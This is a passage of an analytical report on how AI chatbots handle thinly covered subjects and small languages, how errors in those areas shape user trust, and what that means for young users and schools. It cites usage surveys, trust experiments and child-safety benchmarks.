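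The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits to Wikipedia could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. In July 2026, Elisabet Carrera, who runs Wikimedia's Norwegian branch, said that AI search was undermining Wikipedia's whole model (Teknisk Ukeblad, *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell*, 2026). AI search could plausibly reduce volunteering, because a reader who spots a wrong date on Wikipedia can correct it on the spot, while someone who sees it in a chatbot's answer would have to find the page first.

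The fall in visits has been measured, but a fall in volunteers is still only a prediction. The readers who left may mostly be people who wanted one quick fact and would never have edited. If the correction rate c did fall by 8%, the number of errors would settle about 9% higher, which would probably do little harm to a large edition. But if a small edition's only administrator loses interest, c drops to almost zero and errors keep accumulating.

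AI might also help the volunteers who stay. The hoax-detecting program of 2016 did better than people who judged by reading alone, and current models could check thousands of old articles that no patroller will look at again, provided there are reliable sources to check the articles against.

### Knowledge that nobody put online

Some knowledge is outside the balance of errors and corrections because nobody has published it. If speakers of one language know that a certain leaf soothes a burn but have told only their children, a model can't learn this from the web. Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* (2025) makes this point about oral traditions and skills that people learn by doing, and argues that popular models favour Western and institutional knowledge.

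Even published knowledge may be available in only some languages. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, found that the 35 non-English editions cite 2.3 million research publications that the English edition doesn't. A developer who dropped those editions to avoid bad translations would lose some of that coverage. The count covers formal research, so we can infer little from it about the leaf.

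Recordings could fill part of the gap. Public broadcasters' archives are an obvious place to look, since radio interviewers spoke to many people who never wrote anything down. Someone would have to transcribe the recordings, and the people in them, or their families, might not want a remedy they shared turned into free training data.

### Paying for better sources

Katz and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of the effect of a better source. They assembled 915 million words of Yiddish, about three times the amount labeled as Yiddish in mC4. Nearly four-fifths came from some 12,000 scanned books, which the Yiddish Book Center provided by licensing its digital library. The rest included text from news sites, Wikipedia and two discussion forums. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 further on this text and a little English.

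| Test | Original Llama | After Yiddish training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests | 56.8 | 62.6 |
| Translating English into Yiddish | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| Finding names in Holocaust documents | 34.2 | 41.3 |
| Finding the dictionary form of past participles | 5.1 | 50.8 |

The new model also had a higher average score than four other open models of similar size, but another open model beat it on two tests that were machine-translated into Yiddish. The researchers didn't compare it with the large commercial models, which may be much better at Yiddish than Llama was.

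The training took about 207 hours on one graphics processor, or about $620 at $3 an hour. The earlier work of collecting the books, scanning them and building software that could read old Yiddish print cost more. A developer would probably not have paid for that work to serve about a million speakers, but the Center had its own reasons to save the books. The licence allows only non-commercial use of the new model, so a company that wanted the same material would have to negotiate for it.

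Commissioning new text is another option. *SMOL* (2025) presents professional translations for 115 under-represented languages, meant for training and testing. Such data can improve translation software, but the paper warns that better software could put more AI-generated text online in the same languages, which would make later crawls harder to use.

Keeping a source accurate is an ongoing expense, unlike building a corpus. In 2017, the National Library of Scotland hired Susan Ross, who has a doctorate in Gaelic studies, for a 12-month part-time job developing the Scottish Gaelic Wikipedia.

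The entry-and-correction formula can be used to estimate what happens after such a post ends. Suppose a paid editor raises the correction rate of a neglected source from 2% to 50% a month. Within a year, errors fall from 50e to about 2e. If the money then runs out and the rate drops back to 2%, errors rise to about 12e after one year and 36e after five. An editor who spent part of the year training volunteers would remove fewer errors at first, but might leave the source with a higher correction rate after the post ends.

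## What uneven quality does to public trust

Errors like the wrong opening date for the hotel can reduce trust in a chatbot only if someone notices them. The errors people notice could affect their trust in two opposite ways.

People may form a single opinion of a model instead of a separate one for each subject. Good help with spreadsheets may lead them to believe what it says about Tasmanian history too, or a mistake about Tasmania may make them doubt its spreadsheet advice.

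### What one user sees

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on well-covered subjects and 60% of the time on a thinly covered one. If someone asks it 90 questions of the first kind and ten of the second, it will answer 91.5% correctly on average. A user who applied that average to the ten questions would expect fewer than one wrong answer, but would typically get four. A user who judged the chatbot only by those ten would underestimate it on the other 90, expecting 36 wrong answers instead of four or five.

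This user therefore accepts about three more false answers than expected by trusting the model in a neglected domain because it does well in others. If those errors lead the user to distrust the model in other domains too, the user could ignore more than 85 correct answers or spend time checking them all.

But users know only about the mistakes they catch, not the average. Suppose, using invented rates, that they catch 90% of mistakes on subjects they know and 10% on other subjects. The table compares two users. One asks the ten questions about their own town and knows little about the other subjects. The other asks about an unfamiliar town but knows the other subjects well.

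| Questions | Mistakes made | Caught by a user asking about their own town | Caught by a user asking about an unfamiliar town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on well-covered subjects | 4.5 | 0.45 | 4.05 |
| 10 on the town | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

A user who asks about their own town estimates that the chatbot is 64% accurate there and 99.5% accurate on everything else. A user who asks about an unfamiliar town estimates that it is 96% accurate on the town, slightly better than on the subjects they know. The second user can trust the chatbot far too much even if they reason correctly.

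### Whether opinions carry over

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people judge an AI afresh with each new task. They gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant that was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical mistakes, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did the three tasks in varying order, with ten rounds of each. After every round, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

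People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about three points higher, or four in a simpler analysis. So if one person finished a spreadsheet task believing the AI was 95% accurate and another believing it was 65% accurate, the first would start on history with an estimate 9 to 13 points higher. Judging by how strongly beliefs influenced participants' choices, that difference would have a small effect on behaviour, raising the chance of handing a question to the AI from 50% to about 54–56%.

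Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. This seems too strict, because someone who knows nothing about a model's record on a subject can reasonably start from its record on others. A more worrying result is that participants then revised their estimates at about half the rate required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Suppose someone starts by believing that the AI is 90% accurate, with as much confidence as ten earlier answers would justify, and then sees it get six of the next ten answers right. Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 75%, but at half that rate it would fall only to about 82%. Participants also saw the correct answer every time, which rarely happens to people who ask about village history.

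*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from an AI's right and wrong answers across 79 tasks. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. A model that improves in most subjects could therefore become riskier in the few where it doesn't, if people start to rely on it there too.

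People's trust in AI depends to some extent on the task. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students and found that they trusted ChatGPT more for coding than for finding references.

### When people can't check the answer

People seem most likely to carry their trust in an AI from one subject to another when they have no other way to judge it. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, showed 300 people pictures labelled by a simulated AI, without telling them which labels were right. Half saw familiar animals, such as cats, and obscure ones, such as the markhor, a wild goat. The other half saw ordinary shapes and shapes invented for the study.

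Participants judged the AI's answers correctly almost every time on familiar shapes and 90% of the time on familiar animals. On unfamiliar items they were right about half the time, no better than chance. They knew they were guessing, since they rated their confidence at 43 to 47 out of 100 on these items, compared with 98 or 99 on familiar ones.

Participants therefore used the familiar items as a guide. The odds that they accepted a label for an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high when the AI had just been right about a familiar one as when it had just been wrong. For example, if they accepted half the labels after a mistake, they would accept about 61% after a correct answer. This works well if the AI is about equally accurate on both kinds of item, but it would mislead people about a neglected domain, where the model does worse than on the subjects they can check.

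Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, found clear evidence of spreading distrust. They asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants got a simple rule for one crop but had to work out the other for themselves. They saw the AI's past errors on both crops before deciding which predictions to leave to it.

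For some participants, the AI made systematic mistakes on the hard crop, while its predictions for the easy crop stayed as good as possible. These participants let it make fewer of the easy predictions, 35% instead of 46% in one version of the experiment and 41% instead of 52% in the other. The AI's poor performance on a difficult subject therefore made people less willing to use its good advice on an easy one.

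But mistakes on the easy crop could instead lead people to leave more of the hard predictions to the AI. Perhaps they decided to handle the easy crop themselves and treat the AI as a specialist in the hard one. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, however, the AI's mistakes on familiar things made people doubt it more on unfamiliar ones. The difference may be that the farming participants had seen the AI's record on the hard crop, while people looking at an obscure animal had no record to consult. If so, showing users how accurate a model is on each subject could limit how much their trust or distrust carries over from one subject to another. It probably wouldn't stop this entirely, since people relied less on the AI for the easy crop even though they could see its good record there.

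Distrust that spreads from one subject to others would also give developers a commercial reason to improve answers on minor subjects. If a mistake about Tasmanian history drives away a customer who mainly uses the model for spreadsheets, preventing such mistakes is worth more than the history answers earn by themselves. This raises ΔR, the extra revenue from better answers. Borrowed trust lowers ΔR, because people use the model for history whether or not the developer improves its history answers.

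Distrust can also spread from one company's product to another's. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. Part of the damage from a developer's mistakes therefore falls on its competitors, and the developer has no reason to consider that part when deciding how much to spend on quality.

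### From one language to another

The same thing may happen between languages. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked 32 bilingual writers to write one advertisement in English and one in Spanish for the wildlife charity WWF. The writers could use an assistant based on a small Llama model, which followed instructions better in English than in Spanish. The 16 who started in English used its drafting tool 28 times for their English advertisements, compared with 10 times for the English advertisements of the 16 who started in Spanish.

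Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because people who wrote their Spanish advertisement second used the tool more for it than those who wrote it first. But with only 16 people in each group, a few keen users could account for much of the difference. Readers who were shown the advertisements donated about as much whichever language the writer had started with, so using the tool less did not measurably reduce donations.

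Spanish is widely spoken, and the gap in quality could be much larger in Yiddish or Quechua. A larger gap might discourage people more, or it might make clear that they should judge a chatbot separately in each language. None of these experiments compared speakers of small languages with other users, or people who know a niche subject with people who don't. A good test would be to recruit several hundred Irish speakers, randomly assign some to use a chatbot in Irish first, and then measure how much all of them rely on it in English.

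### How much a visible mistake costs

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were especially reluctant to use a forecasting program after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster (summarised in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It suggests that a few mistakes about a village's history could badly damage trust in a model, even if the model were more accurate about the village than most people.

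A more recent experiment with generative AI found a milder reaction. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents among those who saw one error, 24 cents among those who saw three and 21 cents among those who saw five.

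A bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent prize makes sense if the chance of winning is at least 54%, and a bid of 21 cents if it is at least 42%. So when the tool's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, the chance of success implied by the bids fell by only about 12 points. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the bids also reflect doubts about their own skill.

Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but participants' average bids to use AI were 23 and 25 cents, too close to show a real difference. If factual questions work the same way, getting the name of the main street wrong might do no more harm than failing on a difficult point of mining history. However, participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be fell slightly more after easy mistakes.

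Lost trust can also return without any improvement in the subject where the mistake occurred. Pareek and colleagues made their AI 80% accurate at first, then 20%, then 80% again. Before the recovery, some participants read a message that the AI's model had been updated, while others read an apology, a denial, a promise to do better or nothing. The update message worked best and raised trust above its original level, although the AI was equally accurate for everyone. Developers often announce new models, and such an announcement could renew people's trust in a chatbot's answers about Tasmanian history even if the new model's answers are no more accurate than the old one's.

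### Citations that few people check

Links to sources should help people who can't judge an answer themselves, but they may also reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, while others were drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

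People trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust further. One citation raised trust as much as five. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%, and those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have revealed that a source was irrelevant, or people may have checked mainly when they already had doubts.

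On a subject with few reliable pages, a link to one careless article could therefore reassure readers almost as much as a link to a good local history. The experiment took place in March 2024, when fewer people were used to chatbots that cite sources, but people still seem to check sources rarely. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of people who use AI for news regularly click through to the original sources.

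A chatbot could instead encourage people to question an answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments with laypeople and doctors in which an AI gave reasons for its advice when users trusted it too little and reasons against the advice when they trusted it too much. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. The approach might work less well for Weldborough, because a model with only the tour company's article to draw on would have little basis for arguing against it.

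It would be simpler for the AI to say when it is unsure. The experiments on carry-over do not show how well this would work, because they varied how often the AI was right but not how sure it sounded. In the sample screen that Pareek and colleagues published, the AI's message begins "I am certain". A useful follow-up would give some participants the same wrong labels with a warning that the AI had seen few pictures of the animal.

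### What people say and what they do

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments, but they mostly measure what people say about AI. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. About a fifth said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted news in general, and in Britain only 6% trusted chatbots, according to Press Gazette. Yet the share using chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year.

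Among active users of AI for news, 44% trusted it. If these are the 10% who use it weekly, only about 17% of everyone else trusts chatbot answers. Experience may increase trust, which would be evidence against the idea that distrust spreads. But people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them, and people who caught bad mistakes may have stopped. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to distinguish these explanations.

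Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, yet more adults expected AI to affect them badly than well. People who expect harm from AI, for example because they worry about their jobs, can still believe a chatbot's answers. About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, while only 13% used them for news (Pew Research Center), so trust in AI news is a poor guide to how much people rely on chatbots for other questions.

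People may also rely on AI more than they realise. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which people predicted that they would use AI for 20% of easy tasks, but the actual rate was 38%. A survey asking the same people how much they relied on AI might have found about half the true amount. Borrowed trust is therefore hard to rule out using surveys, because someone can tell a pollster that chatbots are unreliable and still ask one for directions to a hot spring.

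The best-known study of AI and news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), measured errors rather than trust. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The journalists found problems in every language and country they tested.

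The EBU concluded that such failings endanger public trust. That is plausible, but professional journalists notice mistakes that most readers miss. If readers miss them, the more immediate danger is that they will trust wrong answers. The error rates are from 2025, and the assistants had already improved since an earlier BBC study.

### Whether minor subjects can affect public opinion

These results support an objection to the idea that neglected domains damage public trust. News has a large audience and plenty of reliable sources, yet chatbots often got it wrong in 2025. Far more people ask about the news than about Weldborough, so mistakes on major subjects could matter much more to public opinion, even if they are less frequent.

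Each minor subject may concern only a few thousand people, but together they could concern nearly everyone, because almost everyone has one of their own, such as a town, a trade or a language. In the worked example, the user who asks about their own town catches eight times as many mistakes on that subject as on all the others combined.

This reply is weak for towns because people rarely ask a chatbot about things they already know. A tourist who asks about hot springs at Weldborough can't judge the answer, and Probert, who could, has no reason to ask.

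The reply is more convincing for trades, because people do ask about their own work. Pew Research Center found that 38% of employed American adults use chatbots for tasks at work. A plumber who asks about an unusual fitting may recognise a wrong answer immediately and may then tell customers about it, although none of the experiments measured how far distrust spreads by word of mouth.

The argument that uneven quality affects public trust is most convincing for languages. A Yiddish speaker can notice that a chatbot's Yiddish is odd without testing its knowledge, because the problem can appear in every answer. If the results for Spanish and English hold more widely, that speaker may also use the chatbot less in English. But where a model writes a small language well, as GPT-5.4 seems to do in Maltese, its fluency could lead people to trust what it says about Malta.

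News coverage can also show an obscure mistake to people who would never have asked the question, as happened when Google advised eating rocks. Such stories probably influence opinion out of proportion to the number of people who received the bad answer, though readers may remember them as jokes and keep using the product.

Researchers could test the objection cheaply by asking several thousand people what wrong answer they last noticed from a chatbot, how they knew it was wrong, and whether they had used the chatbot less since. If most of the answers concerned news, health or arithmetic, neglected domains would have little to do with public distrust. If many concerned people's own towns, trades or languages, and those people had also cut back on using chatbots for other subjects, neglected domains would affect trust much more than the number of questions about any one of them suggests.

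## What uneven quality means for young users

Weak answers on neglected subjects would affect children and teenagers more than adults if young people asked about those subjects more often or caught fewer mistakes. Developers might also have little reason to serve young users well, since few young people can pay for a subscription. Surveys show that most young people now use AI but provide much less information about what they ask it.

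### Homework, games and home towns

Common Sense Media is an American non-profit that rates media for families. Its report *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, 86% of whom had used some form of AI. Of those users, 89% had used it for fun, 85% for schoolwork and 57% for questions about their health or body. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures, partly because it covers only chatbots and its percentages include teenagers who don't use them. Of the 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the study, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for schoolwork, 47% for fun and about a fifth for news.

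These categories describe purposes rather than subjects. "Fun" could include questions about an obscure game, but it often means making something up, and accuracy hardly matters for requests like that. Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives 2026* (2026), an interview study for the British media regulator Ofcom, describes girls who asked for a *Love Island* script starring their classmates and a boy who wanted to see the family dog as a human.

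Models also handle some schoolwork better than others. Algebra is one of the subjects they handle best, but a teacher may also set a project on the history of the pupil's own town, which they probably handle less well. The table gives rough judgements for five kinds of question.

| Subject of the question | Commercial value | Text available | When a mistake becomes obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra homework in English | Fairly high | Plenty | When the teacher marks it |
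| A popular video game | Low | Plenty | At once |
| A small game's latest update | Low | Little | At once |
| The history of the pupil's town | Low | Little | Perhaps never |
| History homework in Irish | Low | Little | When the teacher marks it |

Popular games have large fan sites, so training data covers these games thinly only if an AI developer filters out those pages. One of the filters that Wettig and colleagues compared removes most of them.

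Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often children ask each kind of question. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* calls on developers to share such data with researchers. The usage studies that developers do publish are not much help. The Learning Agency's *Where LLMs Fail* cites an Anthropic study in which 39.3% of college students' conversations with Claude were mainly about creating or improving educational content, but that category could include both calculus and village history.

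Young people may still ask about neglected subjects fairly often. Most have no job or only a part-time one, so few of their questions concern lucrative workplace subjects like contract law. Arjun, a 14-year-old in the British study, said he turned to AI for in-depth answers about "a niche thing" because finding them himself would take hours. One boy can't show how common this is, but his reason is convincing, because a chatbot saves the most effort when no single page answers the question. That is also when its answer is most likely to be wrong.

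### Whom children believe

*Ask Me Anything* (2025) cites work by Danovitch and Alzahabi showing that children trust technological sources selectively. Psychologists study this by presenting children with two sources, such as a person and a robot, and seeing which one they believe. Three meta-analyses by Tong, Wang and Danovitch, cited in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), found that as children get older, they pay more attention to how knowledgeable a source is and less to its social qualities.

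Studies comparing children's trust in machines and in people have mixed results. In a 2024 experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, children trusted a robot over a human. *A race to belief* (2025) cites another experiment in which younger children trusted an inaccurate person more than an inaccurate robot, while older children did not. The younger children may have forgiven the person more easily.

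Children can trust a source selectively only after noticing its mistakes. Even a small child knows a robot is wrong when it calls a ball a shoe. But a child has no reason to doubt a chatbot that gives the wrong year for the opening of a tin mine, and may have seen the same chatbot get a page of algebra right.

Teenagers are divided about how far to trust AI. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 40% of British AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a human, while 43% would trust it less. In the interviews, Revealing Reality found that most children accepted AI's answers without checking the sources, and treated ordinary search results in much the same way.

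Angus, who is 13, said he trusted Google's AI summaries because Google was "a multibillion-dollar company" that wouldn't put its business at risk over an AI. His argument is reasonable for subjects where many customers would notice a mistake, but it fails for neglected domains, where a wrong answer costs the company almost nothing.

Common Sense Media asked children whether AI can tell true things from false ones, and only 35% answered "no", which it counts as correct. The question is a poor test of calibrated trust because neither answer shows whether a child knows to check AI's answers about their town more carefully than its answers about algebra.

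*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) examines age, subject and trust together. Students aged 10 to 18 built chatbots, some for academic subjects and some for hobbies. Both middle-school and high-school students made the academic ones more formal and transparent, and their trust also differed between the two kinds. So children can have different expectations for different subjects. The middle-school students trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified, while the high-school students' trust was more conditional. But the two groups worked in different settings with different teaching, so age may not explain the difference. The study also rated the chatbots' design, not the accuracy of their answers about hobbies.

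### Planted mistakes

The most direct evidence on catching errors comes from older learners. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could check any answer in an online textbook or with a search engine. They earned a small bonus for using a button below each reply to report problems.

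Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who did not. Some people may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, but the low scores suggest many believed what they read. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

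Non-native English speakers and people new to chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and participants who knew little about statistics beforehand had larger drops in their scores. Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew, and beginners often don't know enough to notice a conflict.

Children usually know less about a subject than college students do, so they might catch even fewer errors. But many teenagers have more practice with chatbots than the average adult learner, and in this study people with more practice were better at detecting errors. The study included no children, so it can't show whether they would catch fewer errors than college students.

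The study also did not cover neglected domains. Its subject was statistics, which is well documented, and every participant had a textbook with the right answers. A pupil who asks about a small town has no such book, so the 15% rate could be too high for that pupil, even if age makes no difference.

Games are probably an exception. A teenager who plays a game every day may know it better than any chatbot, and a wrong tip fails as soon as the player tries it. The table below combines the 15% rate with invented figures for a teenager who asks 100 questions.

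| Subject | Questions | Wrong answers | Share caught | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented homework | 60 | 3 | 15% | 2.6 |
| Small games | 30 | 12 | 80% | 2.4 |
| The teenager's own town | 10 | 4 | 15% | 3.4 |

Questions about the town are a tenth of the total but lead to about two-fifths of the mistakes that the teenager goes on believing. Most of the wrong answers are about games, but these do the least damage. For young users, then, the total number of questions about unprofitable subjects matters less than the number whose answers they can't check.

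Homework can make pupils less likely to check AI's answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, attribute missed errors to too much trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains. A pupil with an essay due in the morning could easily have all three. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) surveyed 1,017 American teenagers, 70% of whom used AI for schoolwork. A quarter of those users sometimes handed in its answers unchanged. Having AI check finished work was also common, at 43%. This is sensible in algebra, but on a thinly covered subject it could lead a pupil to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

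None of these studies compares young people with adults on both a neglected subject and a well-served one. Researchers could do so by planting the same number of errors in a lesson on fractions and a lesson on the history of an unfamiliar town, then counting how many errors 12-year-olds and adults catch in each. A larger gap between children and adults on the town's history would suggest that children have particular trouble catching errors in neglected subjects, while an equal gap in both lessons would suggest that they are worse at catching errors whether or not the subject is neglected.

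### What a young customer is worth

Young people bring in little revenue now. Many use free accounts, and developers may not be able to make up for this with advertising. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced support for a California measure that would prohibit advertising aimed at children (Common Sense Media, 2026). OpenAI's support suggests that it didn't expect to earn much from such advertising. However, the measure also replaced two competing proposals, and OpenAI may have liked one of those even less.

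A teenager may still be valuable as a future customer. EMARKETER's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week* treats teenagers' habits as a guide to what young adults will soon do. Among teenage chatbot users, 59% use ChatGPT and 23% use Google's Gemini.

Suppose a 14-year-old might subscribe at $20 a month for ten years, starting at age 22. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that revenue is worth about $690 today. If a good free product now raises the chance of subscribing by five percentage points, it is worth up to $34 per teenager to the developer, before the cost of running the service. For ten million teenagers, that is about $340 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might accept losses on free accounts or student discounts.

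So developers have a motive to please young people, but a much weaker one to give them accurate answers about neglected subjects, because mistakes are much harder to notice than speed or a friendly tone. If the teenager in the table catches 15% of the four mistakes about the town, that is 0.6 mistakes on average. Halving the mistakes would reduce that number by only 0.3, which would hardly affect the teenager's choice of a subscription eight years later.

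Suzy, another of the children Revealing Reality interviewed, once had AI write an essay that was "so bad" she rewrote it herself, but she kept using AI for other homework. If many teenagers are as forgiving, developers will lose little business even over the mistakes teenagers notice.

### Who tests AI for children

Developers respond to test scores, so a shortage of tests of how models answer children would be a sign of neglect. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) criticized safety testing for concentrating on adults. Several tests for children have appeared since, but they mostly measure whether an answer is safe and suitable for a child, not whether it is true.

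In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5. When nothing in the question suggested a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. When the instructions stated the child's age, every model scored above 3.8. The models could write for children but usually didn't unless told to, as one would expect of products made mainly for adults.

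When the researchers reworded the questions to sound like a child's, most kinds of failure became rarer, but the share of replies with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%. Simplifying an explanation may introduce mistakes. The reworded questions also contained extra details, which gave the models more to get wrong.

The same study comes closest to connecting young users with neglected languages. Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi. The drop was worst in small models, though. Several stronger models did at least as well in Urdu as in English, much as the commercial models did in Maltese. Another test, entirely in English, measured whether replies suited a child in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan. Every model did best for Nigeria, although China is far richer, so wealth is a poor explanation for those scores.

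Smaller languages appear in few of these tests. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges testing the apps only in English and in the United States. Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* gives a Czech example in which a child mentions wearing a skirt. Three larger models asked follow-up questions, two of them about what the skirt looked like, which the test counts as a failure to protect the child's privacy. The smallest model passed. A failure like this has little to do with how much Czech text a model was trained on.

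The leading models also perform very differently from one another in English. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on situations such as an adult seeking help to manipulate a child, and failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%. This range suggests that a developer can do much better if it makes the effort.

Some of the money for testing comes from the companies whose products are tested. In May 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute with funding from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropists. The institute says it has full control over its results, and it bars current employees of its funders from its advisory board. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* notes that Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk",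 so it has been willing to criticise companies connected with its funders. KORA says it has no commercial interest in its results.

The institute's budget is $20 million a year, according to the American broadcaster KRDO. That is about 2% of the sum Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments in a year. The institute's adviser John Giannandrea, who used to run AI at Apple, told reporters that the field needs "a benchmark for harm, and specifically for child harm". Such a benchmark would give developers a score to compete on, but it would do little for a child asking about local history unless someone also wrote test questions on that subject.

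Such tests are also slow. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* explains that the institute's staff hold conversations through accounts set to a particular age and review the replies by hand. A full assessment can take weeks, and the product may have changed by the time the results come out.

### School bans and the studies behind them

On September 2, 2026, the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on AI. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils through eighth grade, when they are about 14 (Klein, 2026, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*). High-school students can still use AI for limited purposes. Assistive technology remains available to pupils with disabilities and those learning English (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). Los Angeles went further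 and stopped all of its estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI for a year (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026, *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*).

Neither district can do much about phones at home. Klein (2026) adds in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that switching off generative AI across a district is very difficult and perhaps impossible. In the survey on schoolwork, Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had run into a block on a school device or network. Of those, 59% had switched to a personal device, or about 26% of all teenagers who used AI for schoolwork.

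A ban could lead pupils to absorb fewer mistakes if it reduces their total use of AI. It could also lead them to ask their questions at home instead of in class, where a teacher might spot a wrong answer about the town. Schools could instead teach pupils to check answers, but only 26% of the teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed in class how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

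The districts had little research to guide them. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a Stanford review found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect among 1,686 papers on AI in schools, up from 20 in the previous review in March. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026) counts five new studies of students in American schools, up from none in the previous review, and warns against applying the results to all American schools. Much of the earlier research studied people over 18, and some experiments lasted only 20 minutes (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*).

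Summaries of this research can be misleading too. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pool results from other studies of AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, and the audit found serious flaws in them.

The better studies mostly measure whether AI helps pupils learn, not whether its answers are right. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students. Those with an ordinary chatbot learned less than students who practised with a textbook and notes. Those whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers learned no less than the textbook group, but no more either. Mathematics is one of AI's best subjects,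 so this harm does not come from neglected domains, and even a perfectly accurate chatbot could cause it by doing a pupil's thinking.

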